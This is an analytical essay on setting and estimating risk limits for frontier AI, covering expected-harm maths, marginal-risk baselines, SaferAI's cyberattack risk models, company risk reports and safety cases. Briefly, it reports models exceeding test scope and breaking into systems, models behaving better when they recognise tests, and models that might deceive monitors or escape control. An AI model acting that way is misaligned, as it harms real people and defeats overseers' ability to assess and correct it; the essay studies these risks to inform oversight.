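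To calculate expected harm, a developer multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, as does a 1 in 10 million chance each year of a million deaths, or a single death every ten years. The developer can use the total to compare very different dangers and to work out which safeguard saves the most lives for its cost. But an expected-harm limit treats a small chance of a million deaths the same as an occasional single death, and many people would consider the first much worse.

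Campos and colleagues describe their preferred tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, but their examples state the two separately, as in a maximum chance of a given amount of damage per year. A model can meet one kind of limit and exceed the other. Suppose one company accepts up to a 1 per cent yearly chance of at least $500 million in damage, and another accepts up to $5 million a year in expected damage, which is 1 per cent of $500 million. A model with a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage is well within the first company's limit, but its expected damage is $10 million a year, twice the second company's limit.

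Expected harm becomes hard to use when extinction is possible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on AI safety cases, points out that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. No probability above zero would then be small enough. A company can avoid an infinite result by counting only people alive today, but a one in a billion yearly chance of killing eight billion people still comes to eight expected deaths a year, 80 times the limit in the table. To comply, the company would have to show that the yearly chance was below 1 in 80 billion. A separate limit on the probability of extinction would be more practical, because otherwise every release decision would depend on the estimate of extinction risk, which is the least certain.

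### Added to what?

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on added risk. They want companies to state this limit in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than the same increase for shark attacks. Similarly, a promise not to double a risk would allow almost no added harm if the risk was one in a billion, but a great deal if it was one in ten.

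Added risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). But measuring it requires a baseline to subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often an attack would succeed without language models, and then how much the models add. It notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. If people could lose control of AI systems only because someone built them, the entire risk of losing control is added risk.

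The choice of baseline can also make the limit ineffective. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that companies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. When they compare it with existing models, small additions of risk can add up, as they did with the ten new dams above one town. Ten releases that each add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster can together add 1 in 1,000 without any of them exceeding the limit.

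Williams and colleagues found that, in October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. A careless rival makes a company's own safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks pointless only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Safeguards against accidents, such as harmful health advice, still matter when a rival is careless, because every additional user of a careless model is another person it might harm. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

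*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, rejects the idea of marginal risk as "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". It describes a hypothetical virus laboratory with a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. This is a good objection to using competitors as the baseline, since other laboratories' carelessness doesn't make this one safer. It is weaker against a fixed baseline from before the danger existed, because compared with a world without such laboratories, this one adds its full 1 per cent a month, or about 11 per cent a year.

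### Using a risk limit to choose capability thresholds

A developer with a risk limit must decide whether to apply it directly to each release. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, while a capability is only a sign that harm may follow. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds also often leave out factors outside the model, such as who the attackers are. If more criminals start using a model, the risk rises even if its test scores stay the same.

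Capability thresholds can also hide what people disagree about. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, illustrates this with a conversation about Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. One person thinks they are too weak because an attack that could kill over a million people remains quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5 per cent and finds that acceptable, because inaction seems at least as risky. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about the release, since they accept different levels of risk. With an explicit limit, they would have to argue directly about how much risk to accept.

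The argument against using a risk limit directly is that the risk estimate may be poor. Suppose a company estimates the yearly risk from a model at 1 in 30,000, but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The true risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000, so it could be above or below a limit of 1 in 10,000. A company that wanted to release the model could probably find a defensible estimate below the limit.

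This is why Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. Their approach lets experts debate the estimate before the company has a finished model to sell. Once the model is finished, testers need to establish only what it can do. But the company must redo the calculation when conditions change. Otherwise, its capability thresholds won't account for new attackers any better than thresholds chosen without a risk limit.

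### The procedure of Campos and colleagues

Campos and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. The developer first sets a risk tolerance. It then models the risk by listing the steps through which an AI's abilities could lead to harm and estimating the probability of each. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes.

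The developer uses the risk model to derive pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator (a measure of dangerous ability) and one for a key control indicator (a measure of the safeguards). If the AI model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second. In the paper's fictional example, if a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent.

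Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. In theory, a company could choose its tolerance and the capabilities it wanted, then calculate how good its safeguards had to be. But Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. A company therefore usually has to take its safeguards as given and calculate how capable a model it can allow. If it can't meet the safeguard threshold, it must pause development.

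The hardest step is connecting a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts in a Delphi survey, in which a panel typically answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the answers between rounds. The panel might be asked which hacking task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a test made of such tasks would correspond to the experts' estimates of real-world risk.

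Developers can do much of this work before the final training run. They can use scaling laws to predict which capability thresholds a model will probably cross, and can start early on protections that take a long time to build. During training, they then mainly have to measure the model, check its safeguards and look for dangers that their risk model missed.

### An example with invented figures

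Every figure in this example is invented. A company adopts the added-risk limit from the table, so its model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It considers one scenario, in which groups try to make and release a pathogen. It estimates that:

- groups make five attempts a year;
- 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed without the model;
- 1 per cent would succeed with the model if it had no safeguards;
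- a successful attack has a 10 per cent chance of killing at least 1,000 people.

Without the model, the yearly risk is 5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. With the model, it is 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The model therefore adds 0.0045, which is 45 times the limit. (Strictly, these are expected numbers of events per year, but for such small numbers they are almost the same as probabilities.)

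The safeguards must remove about 97.8 per cent of the added risk, leaving at most 0.0001 of that 0.0045. The example also shows why a company might prefer to limit added risk rather than total risk. The risk without the model is already five times the limit, so no safeguard on the model could bring the total below 1 in 10,000.

If groups made 50 attempts a year instead of five, the model would add 0.045, and the safeguards would have to remove about 99.8 per cent of that. They could let through only a tenth of the share of attacks allowed at five attempts a year, even though the model would be no more capable.

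The company can now calculate its paired thresholds. If the model raises attackers' success rate by d, and safeguards remove a share r of the added risk, the limit requires that 5 × d × 0.1 × (1 − r) be no more than 0.0001, so d can be at most 0.0002/(1 − r). The table adds this maximum rise to the original success rate of 0.1 per cent to give the highest rate that attackers may reach with the model, measured before safeguards.

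| Added risk that safeguards remove | Highest success rate, 5 attempts a year | Highest success rate, 50 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.102% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 97.8% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 20.1% | 2.1% |

With five attempts a year, a company whose best safeguards remove 99 per cent of the added risk must stop before its model raises attackers' success rate above 2.1 per cent. If its safeguards remove only 90 per cent, it must stop at 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's framework uses the terms "meaningful" and "sufficiently minimize" without giving figures like these. The company would still need proxy tests to estimate both the success rate and the share of risk its safeguards remove, since it can't watch real attackers.

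The safeguard figure is the share of the added risk that the safeguards must remove, not the share of harmful requests they must block. A filter that blocks 97.8 per cent of harmful requests may remove a much smaller share of the risk, because an attacker can keep asking. The company should therefore measure how often determined people fail to get dangerous help over weeks of trying.

### One model, one company or the whole industry

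The limit in this example is still incomplete because it covers only one model and one scenario. If six companies each offered five models, and each model added a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total could reach 30 in 10,000 a year. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the risk from all the companies together, and Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems.

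A company can state the limit it assumes for the whole industry's risk and the share it claims, though it can't promise what other companies will do. If the limit for the industry were 1 in 10,000 and six companies took equal shares, each could add a risk of 1 in 60,000. The safeguards in the worked example would then have to remove 99.6 per cent of the added risk.

Adding together the risks from each model can overstate the risk of misuse, because the same five groups may use whichever model is easiest, and a second model that is equally helpful may add little. Addition is more accurate for loss of control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and say a second model like it could double the probability. If several systems escaped and worked together, the danger could be greater than the sum of their separate risks.

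A company also has to add up different kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that under existing frameworks, risks tend to be assessed separately, often with no method for combining them. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the tolerance as a budget that a company divides among capabilities. If the company in the example assigned half its budget to biology and the rest to cyberattacks and loss of control, its biological safeguards would have to remove 98.9 per cent of the added risk instead of 97.8. It would also have to decide whether it could exceed its biology allowance by being safer elsewhere. Some industries allow such trades, but a company that allowed them could offset higher biological risk with better cybersecurity filters.

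### Per year or per release

If a developer sets a limit for each release, the total risk it allows rises with the number of releases. Twelve releases a year at 1 in 10,000 each would allow a total of about 1 in 830 a year. A yearly limit for the whole company avoids this, but it can understate the risk from a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw it. At 1 in 10,000 a year, such a model would carry a risk of about 1 in 500 over twenty years. A developer that publishes weights should therefore state a limit for the whole period in which people are likely to use them.

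Aviation measures risk a third way, per hour of flight. The American limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. A fleet that always had 10,000 aircraft in the air would fly a billion hours in about eleven years. A limit per hour of use suits passengers, who want to know whether their own flight is safe. It is less useful to the possible victims of an AI-assisted attack, because their risk grows with everyone else's use of the model.

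### Which estimate counts

When experts disagree, a developer also has to specify how it will combine their estimates. Suppose the limit is an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and three equally credible experts put a model's added risk at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The middle estimate is half the limit. The average is about 1 in 2,800, more than three times the limit, because the highest estimate raises it so much. A developer that hadn't chosen a rule beforehand could pick whichever result allowed the release.

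The average is the better default when the stakes are this high, because it doesn't discard a credible warning. A worst-case rule is more cautious, but a company can easily make it too cautious by applying it to each input separately. If it set each of four independent inputs at a value with only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, all four would be that bad together only once in 160,000 times. It makes more sense to calculate the full range of results first and then apply the cautious rule to that range.

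A safety margin covers errors that the estimate leaves out. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice calls for a margin that allows for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit this margin. Caputo and colleagues propose a larger margin where measurements are less certain and where the possible harm is more severe.

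In the worked example, a tenfold margin would mean planning for an added risk of 1 in 100,000. The safeguards would have to remove 99.8 per cent of the added risk, the same as if there were ten times as many attempts. The margin would therefore cover a tenfold underestimate of the number of attempts, but not a second error as well.

### Before release, and after an exception

A risk limit that applies only to released models can miss some of the most dangerous periods in a model's development and use. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know much less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about release. Such a limit would not have covered the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A complete statement of accepted risk should include training, testing, internal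 use and the possible theft of a model's weights.

The company also has to recalculate the risk after release. Caputo and colleagues give two reasons to move an existing model to a higher risk tier: a skilled new attacker appears, or someone finds a new way around safeguards. Someone at the company needs to watch for such changes and have the authority to restrict the model.

Finally, a developer should state who can approve exceeding a limit, because a weak rule for exceptions weakens the limit. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto under companies' current frameworks. Campos and colleagues propose separating the managers who take risks from a chief risk officer who challenges them, with the board overseeing both. Koessler and colleagues discuss a veto for the board or a regulator. An executive responsible for the release date should not be able to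 approve an exception alone.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU's code lets developers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable but requires them to set it in advance, so that they can't adjust it to suit a particular release. A company could argue that a model's benefits justify an exception. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count eventually, but they think nobody can yet weigh them against the risks well enough, and would focus on harm until someone can.

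A developer could settle these questions with a statement like this invented one: "From training onwards, and including internal use and theft, all our models together will add less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, compared with the tools available in 2021. We will average the estimates of independent experts and plan to keep the added risk to a tenth of this limit. We will recalculate the risk every six months, and whenever attackers or safeguards change. Only the board may approve an exception, and it must publish its reasons first." If the company in the worked example used the whole limit for that one model, it would need safeguards that removed 99.8 per cent of the model's added risk.

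## Can the risk be estimated well enough to compare with a limit?

The company in the worked example could calculate that its safeguards had to remove 97.8 per cent of the added risk only because its inputs were made up. A real company has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how much its model will help them. Engineers in older industries have methods for making such estimates, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI.

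### Building a risk model

A quantitative risk model begins with one scenario, narrow enough for people to estimate its parts. For example, criminal groups might use an AI model to attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. "AI makes cybercrime worse" would be too broad. The modeller estimates how many groups there are, how many attacks each group attempts per year, what share of attacks succeed and how much damage each successful attack causes. Multiplying these four estimates gives the expected damage per year. The modeller does this once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with it, as in this invented example.

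| Quantity | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $36 million |

None of the four inputs rises by more than 60 per cent, but the expected damage is 3.6 times as high because the increases multiply.

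To estimate the success rate, the modeller splits an attack into steps. For example, attackers might get into a company's network 25 per cent of the time, reach its important machines in 50 per cent of those cases, and then lock the files in 40 per cent of the cases where they reach them. The whole attack would then succeed 5 per cent of the time. If the AI model raises the first figure to 32 per cent and the last to 50 per cent, the overall success rate rises to 8 per cent. From the changes at each step, the developer learns which kinds of help its filters most need to block.

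Each estimate also needs a range. Suppose each of the four inputs in the right-hand column is probably within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the expected damage is probably within a factor of nine (3^√4) of $36 million, or between $4 million and $324 million. If one mistake, such as overrating the AI model, affects all four inputs, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 (3⁴). Modellers usually combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results spread.

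Even a range this wide, with a top about 80 times the bottom, can be precise enough to compare with some limits. A developer with a limit of $1 billion a year could be fairly confident that its risk was below the limit. If the limit were $50 million a year, the developer couldn't tell. The closer the risk is to the limit, the more precise the estimate has to be.

### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

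*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first attempts to do this for AI. The researchers built nine models of attacks for SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable organisations. They first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI, using case studies and reports about known attackers, and had an outside expert check each model. They then linked the models' inputs to two sets of test tasks, the hacking challenges in Cybench and the flaws in real software in BountyBench.

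Murray and colleagues invited 43 human experts to make this link for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and nine took part. The experts imagined an AI system that could solve a given test task and every easier one, then estimated each input for attackers who had that system. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

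This takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible figures.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage, with the largest increase in phishing. In the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce it. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut out some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

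Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of the human experts. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6 per cent on average and by at most 15 per cent. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When Murray and colleagues combined all the inputs, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If a company's limit fell between the two estimates, whether it approved a release would depend on which panel it used. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts alone, so their totals may be too low.

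The human experts' estimates weren't a reliable standard either. Experts who know that they disagree with their colleagues might sensibly give wider ranges, but the correlation between the width of an expert's range and its distance from the group's average was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

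### From a test score to real harm

The weakest part of these models is the link between a test score and an attacker's success. No data connect the two, so Murray and colleagues had to ask for opinions. The tests also measure difficulty imperfectly. Cybench ranks challenges by how long the fastest human team took, so a tedious challenge can count as a hard one. An AI system may solve a task ranked as hard and fail one ranked as easy, although the risk models assume a fixed order of difficulty. A real criminal also has to choose a victim, avoid the police and collect the money, which hacking challenges don't test.

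Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders made no new use of AI. A developer could adjust the results for its safeguards by adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past them, but it would have to estimate that chance too.

Tests also run out of difficult questions. In October 2025, the best systems solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench. The highest capability level in the risk models is a system that can solve every task, so the models can't represent any improvement beyond that. METR had a similar problem in March 2026, when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*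 (2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55. The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom, and it covers only uncertainty about what the model can do, not about what harm might follow.

A controlled uplift trial avoids some of these problems because it measures how much people achieve with and without the model. Murray and colleagues would prefer such trials in principle, but they are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers can't randomly assign elite state hackers to spy on real targets with or without an AI assistant. Trials also measure only existing models, while a company choosing its capability thresholds needs to know about its next model.

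In biology, companies have run trials but have published little that a modeller could use. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported earlier gave ambiguous results. More recently, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", but he gave no figures (reply quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). To use a trial in a risk model, outsiders would need to know at least how many people took part, what they attempted, and how many succeeded in each group.

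Even a perfect trial leaves much of the risk unmeasured. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes two studies that started from hypothetical trial results, such as a 10-percentage-point increase from AI in the share of science undergraduates who could do a difficult piece of laboratory work on a pathogen. Experts then estimated how much these results would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. A trial with undergraduates in a supervised laboratory can't measure how many people would want to attack or how many would give up.

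### Disasters without a record

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because houses burn down every day. When a disaster has never happened, its absence gives only an upper bound on its probability. If it hasn't happened in n years, and conditions have stayed the same, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly probability is below about 3/n. Thirty years without the disaster would rule out a yearly probability above roughly 1 in 10, and it would take 30,000 such years to show that the probability is below 1 in 10,000.

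Smaller incidents are common enough to count. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so the rate in ordinary use could be very different. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from this figure, a modeller would also need to know how often such incidents lead to one, and nobody has a record of that.

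Attackers also change their methods in response to defences and the police, whereas a crack in an aircraft wing grows in the same way whatever the inspection schedule. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and lock its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. A model of its old method would soon be out of date. Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to model. If nobody attempts an attack today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero, so the modeller has to guess how many people will start.

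Some models can recognise signs that they are being tested, and this makes good results less informative. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests for dangerous behaviour without a failure. If it behaves the same way in real use, the rule above puts its failure rate below about 0.3 per cent. But if it recognises 900 of the tests and behaves better in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3 per cent. A company that doesn't know how many tests the model recognised can't tell which bound applies. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

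The risk of losing control of AI is hard to estimate for most of these reasons. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of it "nascent". There are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even for the next few months, because AI systems that improve AI research could suddenly produce far more capable ones.

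### A low estimate and a well-supported one

Anthropic's August report is a detailed attempt to assess this kind of risk without numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low and supported this rating with eight main claims. One is that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without detection. Another is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic thinks it is "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe. These claims are much like the inputs of a risk model, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied together as probabilities can.

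Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

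A hypothetical calculation shows how a risk estimate can be low even when little evidence supports it. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes the company's tests. A pass reduces that chance to 1.1 per cent if the tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models, but only to 8.2 per cent if they catch 20 per cent. A more optimistic reviewer who starts at 1 per cent and uses the weaker tests ends up at 0.8 per cent, the lowest of the three estimates, even though the tests barely changed the starting guess.

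A company that compares its risk estimate with a limit has to show how likely its methods were to reveal a higher risk if there was one. It could do this by training a model to misbehave and checking whether its testers notice. It also has to revisit any estimate that depends on what a model can't yet do, since the next model may be able to do it.

METR's review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. The review came three days before Anthropic published its analysis of the nine test runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its scope.

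The ratings have also changed over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's models that summer to be "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the model's first weeks on the market had passed without a major incident. Weeks of heavy use provide useful evidence about frequent problems but little about rare ones. Even if a model caused one disaster a year on average, the chance of six weeks without one would be about 89 per cent.

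*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that the rating had gone from "very low" to "low" by August 2026. The change shows that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or become a hundred times greater. The same commentary notes that Anthropic had also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Any estimate of residual risk made during those months, whether in words or numbers, would have overstated how well the filters worked.

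METR has been more critical of Anthropic's ratings for automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) found inadequate support for the February report's conclusion about this risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this review, METR had the internal data behind its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, so it could question a particular judgement as well as the quality of the argument.

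### Arguing for safety without a number

A developer that doubts its numbers can make a safety case instead. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is acceptably safe for our staff to use", and breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it. These might be that the model can't escape its test environment, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could shut the model down in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs and emergency drills. Critics can then dispute a particular claim instead of a single overall figure.

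A risk model follows events from a cause to the harm and is meant to cover every important scenario, while a safety case follows the steps of an argument. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the two work well together because a risk estimate can serve as evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

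In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity.

OpenAI's procedure is more concrete than its aspiration. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment of the model and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond to that report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training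 pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

These are good defences against wishful thinking, and a company could adopt them whatever its view of numerical risk estimates. But the senior reviewers all work for the company, and none of the rules that 卜 describes sets a level of risk at which they must use their veto. Suppose two reviewers accept every claim in the case and agree that about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster remains. One could approve the run and the other veto it without either breaking the guidelines.

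A safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe", as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* puts it, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. That standard doesn't have to be a probability. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists other criteria that industries use, such as whether the operator has adopted the best available technology or whether the people at risk have consented. Consent is hard to obtain when an accident could affect anyone. A company can more easily show that it uses the best available safeguards, but those may not be good enough for the most dangerous abilities.

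A safety case can work without a stated limit when the margin is large. For example, a model that can't write a working program won't shut down a power grid, and reviewers can accept that argument without agreeing on an acceptable probability of harm. Companies could rely on such arguments while their models were weak, but the arguments are harder to make about a model like Astra, which has found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software. Once the case depends on how often safeguards fail, reviewers need a limit to judge whether the failures are rare enough.

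An argument that a system is safe also becomes less certain with each uncertain claim it depends on. If it depends on ten independent claims and the company is 95 per cent sure of each, the company can be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten are true (0.95^10). To be 99 per cent sure of all ten, it would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of each. One false claim wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster, but the company would no longer have shown that the system was safe. The claims may also not be independent, since a model that can deceive its monitors may be able to deceive its testers too.

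Cotra's more basic objection is that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so auditing them would be premature. Cotra wants outside investigators to gather evidence on the main open questions and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Some of this work has started. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies.

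### Are rough numbers better than none?

SaferAI's case for rough numbers relies partly on the history of nuclear power. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the industry's first probability estimates were poor, but making them forced experts to publish their methods and invite criticism, and the estimates and the reactors both improved. SaferAI suspects that some AI companies already make such estimates but don't publish them because numbers this rough "seem unserious". A numerical prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and the damage stays flat, the modelers have to explain why.

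The opposing worry is that people will trust an estimate more as it is passed on. A board may remember the $36 million from the invented ransomware example and forget that the range ran from $4 million to $324 million. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and added that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. The Frontier Model Forum is also cautious about risk thresholds.

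The totals from SaferAI's exercise would mislead people if quoted as forecasts. But because Murray and colleagues published how they reached them, readers can see that the simulated experts gave lower figures than the human experts and that one expert seems to have missed the baseline. A rating of "low" could rest on similar mistakes, and readers would have no way to find them. The word also carries authority, as a number does, particularly when a company uses it to justify a release.

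Risk estimates are therefore worth publishing with their ranges and inputs, and they should be produced by people who aren't responsible for the release date. Developers can already use them to see which step of an attack matters most, or which safeguard would remove the most risk, because those comparisons can be right even when the estimate of total risk is far off. Deciding whether a model is just under a limit is much harder. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform that decision without determining it. This is sensible while two panels' estimates for the same scenario can differ tenfold, as long as a company that overrides an estimate publishes that estimate.

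## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

Even with a perfect estimate of a model's risk, a developer can't decide whether to release it until someone has decided how much risk is too much. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have made that decision for decades and have published their limits.

### Limits in other industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two risk limits, as the country's nuclear industry does. It treats a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases. People tolerate risks between the limits in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that the operator keeps those risks as low as is reasonably practicable.

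HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers. For members of the public, who have the risk "imposed on them", the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

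HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many deaths, because it believes society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 or more people, its estimated frequency must not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political decision about industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

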